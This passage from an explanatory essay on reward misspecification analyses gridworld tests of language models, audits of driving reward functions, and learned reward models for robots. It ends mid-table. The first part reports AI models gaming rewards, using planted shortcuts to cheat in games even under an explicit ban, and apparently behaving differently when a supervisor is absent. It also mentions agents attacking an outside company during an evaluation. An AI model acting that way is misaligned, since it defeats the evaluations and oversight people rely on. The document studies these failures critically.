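| Tomato Watering | 10.72 / 3.64 | 13.26 / 3.41 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 7.78 / 3.78 |
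| Boat Race | −18.98 / −14.00 | 9.43 / 12.66 | −19.94 / −9.06 | 24.07 / 48.42 |
| Box pushing | 37.42 / 28.52 | 41.18 / 34.78 | 42.40 / 34.10 | 32.32 / 22.82 |
| Off-switch | −46.55 / −45.92 | −33.36 / −17.77 | −8.92 / 30.41 | −1.64 / 41.27 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models exploit flawed rewards without any training. The wide gaps in the first two rows seem to support this. In one recorded Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini settles into a two-cell loop after step 36. It continues the loop after writing in its reasoning that it has been going back and forth.

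Qwen3 Thinking, by contrast, completed laps without being given any description of the task. Its hidden score averaged 48.42, where a perfect run of 50 clockwise moves scores 50.

### Were these models hacking a reward?

The main objection is that the models were not told what to do. The prompt gave them the grid, the symbol for their own position and the four possible moves, but did not state a goal or explain the other symbols. Çağatan and Zhao left the goal out deliberately, because a model that recognised a well-known safety test might imitate the safe answer. The published prompts also contain no reward figures, so the models had no visible reward to pursue.

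In several grids, the scores also fit guessing better than hacking. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini scored 28.09 and 13.39 on the two measures, close to the 29 and 14 that a policy would score by always taking the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao confirm that all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model that always took the detour would have earned about 40 in visible reward and done better than GPT-5-mini on both measures.

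In Boat Race, 50 steps of either laps or rocking would earn 25 points. GPT-5-mini earned 9.43, so it was not exploiting the loophole very well. At the model's high-effort reasoning setting, its hidden score rose from 12.66 to 21.2. This increase of two thirds suggests that part of the problem was poor reasoning about the grid, although Çağatan and Zhao call the two results comparable and treat the loop as a stable tendency.

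The off-switch grid gives the clearest evidence that an agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. The agent's path runs through a tile that has a 50% chance of interrupting it, which freezes it until the episode ends. Stepping on a button first disables the interruption. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, and the hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route earns 42 when the agent isn't interrupted, and the route via the button earns 38.

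Qwen3 Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.27 on this grid. But in its reasoning it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, and after walking into the tile and being frozen, it concluded that it had picked the item up. Its average visible reward was −1.64, since an interrupted episode of 50 steps loses 50 points. Pressing the button would have earned it about 40 points more per episode. A model pursuing visible reward would have pressed the button, and so would one that understood the tile but disregarded the designers' wishes.

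Tomato Watering and box pushing fit the hacking interpretation better, because unsafe behaviour raises the visible reward in both. Qwen3 Instruct, whose two tomato scores are identical, evidently stayed out of the bucket and earned 5.01, while GPT-5-mini earned 13.26. With the box, a careful route scores 43 on both measures and a careless one scores 45 and 35, so the gap can reach 10 points. Qwen3 Instruct's average gap was 8.3, most of that maximum, although Çağatan and Zhao say this grid shows no large divergence. But the models saw no reward in these grids either, so they may have walked into the bucket because it looked like a destination and pushed the box because it was in the way.

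To test the objection, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3 Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, and its visible reward rose from −19.94 to 6.82. The original hidden score means that the boat had gone a net distance of slightly more than one lap in the wrong direction, although they describe this behaviour as a clear exploit. Once the model knew the goal, it managed almost three laps in the right direction. Ambiguity about the goal therefore explains much of the failure in this case.

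Çağatan and Zhao draw a different conclusion, because the instructed model still did much worse than Qwen3 Thinking, which had no instructions. That comparison shows that a capable model can work out the task from the grid, but not that Qwen3 Instruct was hacking. A model that knows the goal and still completes only three of a possible six laps may be bad at navigating. The test also covers only one model and one grid, so it doesn't show what the models would do in Absent Supervisor or Tomato Watering if told the goal.

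Leike and colleagues had already considered whether such tests are unfair, asking how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket is not an ingenious sprinkler system. They answer that designers will make mistakes of this kind, so agents should follow the spirit of an objective rather than its letter. This is a good reason to want agents that can guess the designer's intent, but an agent that fails to do so has not necessarily exploited the reward.

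A fairer test would tell the model what is allowed and then see whether it cheats. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which uses text games such as Wordle. They give the model access to files, plant a shortcut such as the hidden answer or a bug in the game's code, and have a program flag any use of it. Five models played under three kinds of prompt: one that gave only the rules of the game, one that also told them to follow the rules, and one that explicitly forbade hacking. The models cheated less under stricter prompts, but some cheating remained even when the prompt forbade it.

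Across all 21 games and 12 models, Roth and colleagues found at least one such shortcut in an average of 17% of runs. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Some of these cases may be harmless curiosity, since just opening the answer file counts as a hack. But ambiguity does not easily explain the results under an explicit ban, which are better evidence of deliberate cheating than the untrained gridworld results.

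METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its estimate of how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete ranges from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scores attempts to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judges that agents that attacked an outside company during a July security evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

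### Training on the flawed reward

In the second half of their study, Çağatan and Zhao avoided the problem of the missing reward by training four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt the same episode several times (four in this study) and then makes the moves in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The prompt still stated no goal, but the reward now shaped the model's behaviour.

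Before training, all four models did very badly on both measures. The table gives the approximate results for the two larger ones.

| Grid and model | Visible, before | Hidden, before | Visible, after | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |

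The first row covers only two of the three runs because the third stalled. Çağatan and Zhao had to stop the runs of the 14-billion-parameter model on these two grids early because of their cost.

In Boat Race, models of every size learned to rock back and forth on one arrow. The larger two came close to the maximum visible reward of 25 while making no progress around the track, which is ordinary reward hacking. Hidden scores rose during training because the untrained models often went the wrong way, but they rose only to zero out of a possible 50.

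Absent Supervisor has the more worrying result. The 7-billion model's scores roughly match those of a policy that always takes the shortcut. The 14-billion model's scores of 40 and 25 are close to the 42 and 27 of a policy that takes it only when unsupervised. Always taking the shortcut would average less than 35, however short the route, because the goal is worth 50 and half the episodes lose 30. The larger model scored 40, so it must often have taken the detour when the supervisor was present. This inference relies on averages, not recorded routes, but it suggests that the larger model learned to behave differently when watched.

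Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap between the two scores narrows at 14 billion parameters, but their rounded figures give a gap of 15 points at both sizes, as one would expect from an agent that crosses the tile in every unsupervised episode. The larger model has a better hidden score because it behaves well under supervision. A designer looking only at that improvement could easily mistake it for safer behaviour.

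They attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. In their account, a language model can read the grid well enough to find a rewarding move straight away, so it never tries the safe alternative. They tested several remedies:

- In Absent Supervisor, a training method that gives credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes led to the same behaviour.
- A prompt that encouraged the model to explore delayed the unsafe policy there but did not prevent it.
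- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for randomness in the model's output changed little in any of the grids they trained on, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

But exploration could not have solved the problem in these two grids, because the visible reward does not favour the safe policy in either. In Boat Race, a model that tried a lap would earn no more than it would by rocking. In Absent Supervisor, a model that tried the detour when the supervisor was absent would earn less than it would by taking the shortcut. None of the four remedies changed the visible reward.

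Poor exploration better explains the failures in Island Navigation, where the visible reward and hidden score agree. The agent must reach a goal without falling into the water, which ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, apparently because ending the episode early lost them fewer points than wandering. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, so a model that reached it would have had a reason to change its behavior. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs found the goal and scored close to the maximum of about 45.

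## What can be checked when the reward function can be read?

In Boat Race and Absent Supervisor, you can work out which behaviour scores best with a few sums. Anyone who can read a reward function can do similar sums before training an agent on it. Knox and colleagues did this for research on driving. They collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten, they reconstructed the reward in detail, usually by writing to the researchers who had designed it.

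The audit consists of eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not a result, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| 2. Preference order | The worse of two drives, by general agreement, has the higher return |
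| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving scores better than staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained agents have a bad habit that raises their return |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until the agent behaved well |
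| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward, the discounting, the length of a step or the conditions that end an episode |

### Paying for a way of driving

Thirteen of the 19 reward functions included shaping, and two more arguably did. Some deducted points for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. Others rewarded the car for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles.

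These are all usually signs of good driving, but not in every situation. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues cite the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning, which advise designers to reward the results they want and let the agent work out how to achieve them.

Shaping can also do harm that designers don't notice. The agent learns faster, which looks like an improvement, but the best policy under the shaped reward may be worse than the best policy under the true one. To notice this, designers would need to keep the two rewards separate and report both. Eight of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely were shaped, and none of those eight papers separated the two. Only two of the eight acknowledged the shaping. One of these, on a racing game, reported that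 its cars took poor lines through the track partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

### A loop that pays, and how to remove it

In the classic case of shaping gone wrong, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle where it was riding towards the goal.

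*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move right, towards the goal.

| | No shaping | Bonus for moving right | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
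| One move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Right and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |

With the bonus, an agent that goes back and forth earns 1 point every two moves. Riding straight to the goal from the far end earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. The agent that goes back and forth reaches the same total after 212 moves, and it can keep earning points if nothing ends the episode.

The last column shows the remedy, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

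$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. In the table $\gamma$ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving right gains 3 points and moving left pays them back.

This leaves the best policy unchanged because the shaping rewards cancel over an episode. Without discounting, they add up to

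$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_1).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If all final states have a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_1)$, which depends only on where the episode started. The shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The same cancellation works with discounting. Policies that are nearly optimal also remain nearly optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the best one.

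Suppose a driving reward deducts 1 point per step for each metre between the car and the centre of its lane. A car that moves over by a metre for 20 steps to give a cyclist room loses 20 points. If the designer instead uses the negative of this distance as a potential, the car loses 1 point when it moves over and gets it back when it returns. The reward still guides the learner towards the centre of the lane, but the car loses no points overall for passing the cyclist safely.

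Ng and colleagues also proved that shaping without this form may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the task. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of each action's value, which experience can then correct. A good potential therefore approximates the return that the best policy would earn from each state. In one of Klassen's grids, each step subtracts 1 point and a move succeeds 80% of the time, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

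But the guarantee covers only the shaping. If the reward underneath ranks a crash above a safe stop, potential-based shaping preserves that ranking too.

### A crash or a parked car?

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assume that everyone involved would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision, so a sensible reward function should score the parked car higher.

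They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, because the tenth came from a task in which collisions appear impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows four of those seven, followed by the two that passed.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
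| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with planned manoeuvres | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Junction with crossing traffic | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The crash figure in the last row, −2,342, follows from the published formula at the speed Knox and colleagues assume. Their appendix gives −515.71, which leaves out the impact speed, but their later calculations agree with −2,342.

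The first row comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, as much as it gives for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It also gives 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of speed gained and deducts the same amount for each one lost. This speed term works like a potential that is not reset to zero at the final state. A car that hits something at 60 kilometres per hour therefore keeps 3 points that it would have lost by braking to a stop, far more than the damage penalty.

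The roundabout reward deducts 10 points for a collision, but a car can earn up to 5 points per step at ten steps per second, so the penalty cancels only a fifth of a second of driving at the maximum reward. The reward in the third row fails for the opposite reason. It penalizes a car so heavily for driving below its target speed that the car loses thousands of points by waiting until the time limit, but only 50 by colliding. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same fault, in which a car stuck behind an obstacle can score better by driving into it than by waiting.

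The driving formula with a collision weight of 50 has this problem too. That weight was enough to make the car brake for a lorry 24 metres ahead. But on a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns about 5,000 points for progress and loses 50, while a parked car earns nothing. A designer who tested only the last few seconds before an impact would miss this.

The check does not prove that agents trained on these rewards will crash on purpose. All nine rewards score a safe arrival above a crash, and a car that crashes loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the trip, so an agent that can drive safely has some reason to do so. This reason weakens as the car approaches its destination. Under the CARLA reward, a car that crashes 10 metres before the end loses about 12 points out of 1,003. The faulty ranking matters most when the agent cannot remove the risk, for instance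 in thick fog, and would do better to stop or not set out.

Comparing drives in this way can also expose problems with terms that look harmless. Knox and colleagues consider a progress term that rewards the share of the route completed. One taxi always drops its passengers off halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both earn the same expected reward, but most passengers would prefer the second.

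### The indifference point

A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still tolerate far too many crashes. The third check measures this by asking how reliable a driver has to be before driving scores better than staying parked. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

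$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Take an invented reward that gives 100 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash. Then $p$ = 900/1,000 = 0.9. That looks cautious, since a crash costs nine times as much as a success earns, but it means nine successful trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres long, the car covers 90 kilometres on the successful trips and 5 on the one that ends in a crash, or 95 kilometres per collision. In general,

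$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}.$$

Knox and colleagues compared their results with accident statistics for American drivers. Their lowest benchmark was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they estimated by multiplying the usual rate for that age by 37. Under all nine rewards, driving scored higher than staying parked even at a higher crash rate than that. The seven that ranked the crash above the parked car have no indifference point, because driving scores higher even if every trip ends in a crash.

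The junction reward breaks even at one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The crowd-driving reward, the strictest of the nine, breaks even at one every 1.02 kilometres, about 2,000 times the crash rate of the drunk teenage driver. One of the nine rewards comes from the racing-game paper, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Of the other eight, six still rank the crash first.

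These figures depend on several assumptions. Knox and colleagues had to guess some trip lengths and speeds, and they did not discount later rewards, although nearly all the papers did so in training. The accident statistics cover collisions reported to the police, while the crowd-driving car moves at little more than walking pace over 40 metres. Its return of −120 for staying parked comes from losing 1 point per second until a two-minute limit. If the limit were longer than about 39 minutes, staying parked for the whole time would score worse than crashing. But these errors would have to be enormous to close a 2,000-fold gap.

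If a reward function gives 1 point per metre driven and nothing for staying parked, the collision penalty at the indifference point equals the number of metres driven per collision. If the designers want at least 2,000 kilometres between collisions, the penalty has to be 2 million points, a figure few people would guess from the formula. A penalty of 50 points puts the indifference point at one collision every 50 metres.

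Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money to make such weights easier to choose. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which gives a starting point for weighing a small risk of death against time or fuel. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, are harder to price.

### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from moving?

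One objection is that an agent cannot learn to drive under such a penalty. At first it crashes on almost every trip, so if each crash subtracts 2 million points and staying parked subtracts none, it soon learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs. On this view, the low penalties in the published rewards were a practical way to get learning started.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reject low penalties as the solution. A penalty low enough for a beginner is too low for a more skilled agent, so no fixed value works for both. They recommend starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value during training. The low penalty is then temporary shaping, and the reward that defines the task stays the same.

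This reply makes sense in principle, but they did not train any agents to test it. They leave it to future work to show that an agent can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks. Their argument shows that a low penalty misdescribes the task. How hard it is to train a car with the right penalty is a separate, practical question.

### Loopholes and incomplete descriptions

The fourth check applies when a trained agent keeps doing something undesirable. The designer takes a recording of the behaviour, makes the smallest change that removes the undesirable part, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the undesirable version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. The back-and-forth movement in Boat Race would fail this check.

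Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes of this kind in the driving papers. They suspect the designers noticed any dramatic ones during development and adjusted the reward. The racing cars that stayed in the middle of the track are a milder example, since this limited their performance without ruining it.

One warning sign is overlapping terms. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice. Another is an incomplete published description, which limits what an outsider can check. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end an episode, all of which affect the result. For example, a penalty of 0.1 per step subtracts 1 point per second if a step lasts a tenth of a second, but only 0.05 points per second if it lasts two seconds.

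### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error. They wrote a sum of weighted terms, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the terms until they were satisfied.

Tuning a reward by trial and error fixes visible problems, but the reward may end up suited to one algorithm, one set of test roads and one length of training. Designers also tend to train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, so they may deploy a policy that the trials never produced. Short trials can miss failures like that of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agent, whose true reward rose at first and then fell with further training. Knox and colleagues do not object to tuning a separate shaping reward by trial and error, or to changing the main reward because an agent's behaviour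 has taught the designers something about what they want.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design a reward function. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American research universities, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

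The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The participants had to assign just four numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
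|---|---|---|
| Hungry | $a$ | $b$ |
| Not hungry | $c$ | $d$ |

Setting $a$ and $b$ to 0 and $c$ and $d$ to 1 reproduces the true score exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from that reward. But 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one arrangement of the food and water.

One participant chose −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for $a$ to $d$. These values rank the best state highest and the worst state lowest, but they also let an agent earn close to half a point per step, up to about 100 points per episode, by staying at the water and drinking without ever eating. When the food is near, going to it is still worthwhile. When food and water are in opposite corners of the smaller grid, nine steps apart, the agent has only a 0.9⁹ = 39% chance of reaching the food before it is thirsty again, and staying at the water becomes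 the best policy.

Booth and colleagues trace most of these errors to how participants thought about rewards. In the recorded sessions, 83% of participants judged how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The seven driving rewards that favour a crash have the same weakness. A penalty of 10 looks large compared with the reward for one step but is small compared with the reward for a whole drive.

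The study also looked for overfitting, which here means that a reward works well with one algorithm but poorly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy arrangements, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms, which the study counted as overfitting. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 over 5,000 training episodes with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031.

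The 68% figure is probably too high. The threshold was a difference of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or only four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. Booth and colleagues also did not check whether the submitted reward worked better with the participant's own algorithm, so some of these cases may be poor choices made in a hurry.

Their computer experiments are stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One reward function kept the agent fed for about 47 steps per episode at 0.8 but only about 6 at 0.99. These scores cover all of training, so they partly measure how fast the agent learned. But a designer using trial and error sees the same kind of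 score, and can easily mistake a reward function that suits the current settings for one that describes the task well.

The study used one simple grid and mostly student participants, so the percentages may not apply to engineers who spend months on a reward function. However, those engineers have to balance many more than four numbers.

### Driving rewards in 2025

Later driving papers still use most of the practices that Knox and colleagues criticised. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes shaping as a common response to infrequent rewards and warns that it can change which behaviour scores best. It repeats the textbook advice about rewarding results but concludes that shaping will remain useful until someone finds a better way to learn.

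*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists reward terms that include bonuses for reaching waypoints, for pointing the car in the right direction and for every step without a collision. A parked car receives the same collision-free bonus as a moving one. A waypoint bonus encourages the same looping as the arrows in Boat Race unless the car can collect it only once per waypoint.

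*CaRL* (2025) uses a simpler reward, which the agent earns only for completing its route. Offences such as speeding reduce it by a percentage while they last. The paper compares this reward with an established one that combines many terms. When each training update used 1,024 recorded steps instead of 256, the agent with the simple reward improved greatly and overtook the one with the complex reward. This is good evidence that a driving agent can do without elaborate reward shaping if it has enough data.

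A readable reward function can still reward risky driving. If route completion is the only source of reward, the return can't fall below zero, so a car that crashes halfway would score higher than a parked one unless the crash carries a separate penalty. This is at least easy to notice in a short formula.

### What reading misses

Some faults lie outside the reward formula, so reading it does not reveal them. Agents playing Riverraid found a bug that halts the plane, which a reader could not have discovered from the reward function. A reader would also miss a faulty sensor, or code that measures progress along the wrong road. A reader can check what a term is supposed to measure, but finding out whether it does so requires running the simulator.

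Missing terms are also hard to see, because a reader who goes through a formula line by line thinks about what is there. To find what is missing, they need a separate list of everything that matters, such as the one Knox and colleagues made for driving. Nine of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed had no term for comfort, and the reviewed rewards consistently ignored fuel and other running costs. But the people who write such a list may not think of an effect until an agent causes it.

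Reward terms that are reasonable separately can also be harmful together. According to the 2025 survey of motion planning, a car rewarded for staying near the centre of the lane, in addition to the usual safety rewards, can end up following slow traffic indefinitely, which keeps it central and avoids collisions but makes little progress. A reward with eight terms has 28 pairs that might interact this way, and the outcome also depends on the weights and, as in the highway merge, on how busy the road is.

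Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, and they doubt that anyone can search for loopholes by hand in a task as complex as driving. They suggest building on programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic situations, which would make reward checking more like the stress tests that also work on learned rewards. Reading is also not enough to check reward code written by a language model, because a person can inspect the terms but has to run the code to see how they behave together.

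## Why can an accurate learned reward model still train bad behaviour?

A learned reward model has no readable formula, so people usually test its predictions. They hold back some comparisons, fit the model to the rest, and count how often it gives the higher total reward to the recording the rater chose in the held-back comparisons. Tien and colleagues built reward models that got more than 90% of held-back comparisons right, but robots trained with them still learned to spin, flail or move a spoon behind a patient's head.

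In reward misidentification, the model learns to reward a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the recordings instead of the goal itself. The comparisons held back for testing come from the same kind of recordings, so the feature predicts them well too. But a policy trained on the model moves towards whatever scores highest, which may be behaviour that has the feature without achieving the goal.

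### Three robot tasks

In the first task, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The true reward for reaching subtracts the distance between fingertip and target and a penalty for large joint torques.

To produce the recordings, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and then made it act at random on 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its steps. Their largest data set has 324 recordings. Pairing each recording with every other gives 52,326 comparisons. A program labelled each comparison by the true return, so the labels contained no mistakes. The reward network also received every quantity that the true reward depends on. A separate set of 60 recordings provided 1,770 test comparisons.

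They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The scratching robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in a circle. The feeding robot did better but still failed about 40% of the time, compared with 1% with the true reward.

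The reward network had not simply memorised its training data, because its accuracy on new comparisons was close to its accuracy on the old ones. A bad policy could also mean that the training algorithm had failed to maximise a perfectly good reward. To check this, Tien and colleagues scored both policies on both rewards:

| Task | Policy trained on | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
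| Reaching | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 |
| Reaching | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 |
| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 |
| Itch scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scores the bad policy above the good one. The training algorithm worked, and there is no reason to expect that a better one would have produced the good policy. In a fourth task, with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the reward fitted to the most data scored the good policy at 816 and the policy trained with that reward at only 191. That policy also failed, but because the algorithm had not found the behaviour that the learned reward favoured.

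Most of the test comparisons were probably easy, so the high accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If the six levels of randomness are equally common among the 60 test recordings, about 85% of the test pairs compare runs with different levels. Any feature that gets steadily worse as the robot acts more randomly will rank most of those pairs correctly. Training on a flawed reward also tends to produce a robot that skilfully does the wrong thing, and the recordings contain no such robot.

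### The spoon behind the head

In the feeding task, the true reward subtracts the distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the recordings show the spoon approaching from the front. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward used the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance.

Let $x$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the face and positive behind the mouth. A reward based on distance is $-|x|$, while one based on the signed difference is $x$. The positions in the table are invented.

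| Spoon | $x$ | Distance reward | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | 20 | −20 | 20 |

The two rewards are equal in front of the face, since $-|x| = x$ whenever $x$ is zero or negative, so no number of comparisons between frontal approaches can distinguish them. Behind the mouth, the distance reward falls while the signed reward keeps rising, so a policy trained on the signed reward gets more reward by pushing past the mouth and around the head.

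Including a few recordings from behind the head in the test set might not reveal the problem either. Suppose 30 of the 1,770 test comparisons include such a recording, and the signed reward gets all 30 wrong and the rest right. Its accuracy would be 98.3%, higher than the actual reward model's 97.6%. Rare situations have little effect on accuracy averaged over all comparisons, even though a policy can spend a whole episode in one of them.

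### Looking inside a learned reward

To see what the networks had learned, Tien and colleagues made saliency maps. They took one episode of the trained policy, fed it to the reward network, and calculated for each input $i$ and each time step $t$

$$g_{i,t} = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

This gradient is how fast the predicted reward changes as that input rises slightly. In the feeding task, the gradient for the signed difference stayed positive for nearly the whole episode. With a correct reward, it would turn negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth.

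The reaching map explains the spinning. The true reward doesn't depend on the arm's rotation speed, but high speed and high reward coincided slightly more often than chance in the recordings, so the network learned a small positive gradient for speed. A small gradient is harmless as long as the input changes little. If the gradient were 0.05, for example, a change in speed of 2 would add 0.1 points, but a change of 60 would add 3. The spinning robot reached speeds far outside the range of the recordings, and the gradient became its main source of reward. The map also showed that the network rewarded moving the fingertip the wrong way along one axis, and rewarded torque at one joint when it should have penalised it.

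Saliency maps give people only a limited way to interpret a learned reward. A gradient describes the network only near the situations in the episode examined, which came from a policy that had already gone wrong. The inputs here also had names such as "velocity of joint 1", so a person could see immediately that a positive gradient was suspicious. With camera images, each gradient would belong to a pixel, which would make such problems harder to spot.

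### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and missing information

Tien and colleagues next changed the conditions one at a time, starting with distractors, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, these are the joint angles, the rotation speeds and the target's coordinates. Performance got worse almost in proportion to the number of distractors the network received, and removing them all improved the policy drastically. In the feeding task, removing them made little difference, because the network had misused an input it needed, the difference between spoon and mouth.

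Label errors also harmed the policies more than you would expect from the reward models' accuracy. In one test, a simulated rater chose between recordings with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it mislabelled about 3% of the pairs. The reward model trained on these labels was at least as accurate on test data as one trained on error-free labels, but its policy performed far worse. Fitting the reward model assumes exactly this formula, so a wrong assumption about the rater can't be the cause. Across these experiments, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy trained worse policies than others with 98.5%.

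Hiding relevant information had the largest effect. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that describe the food, such as how much of it is in the mouth and how much is on the floor:

| Reward used for training | Food inputs | True return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Visible | 126.1 | 0.973 |
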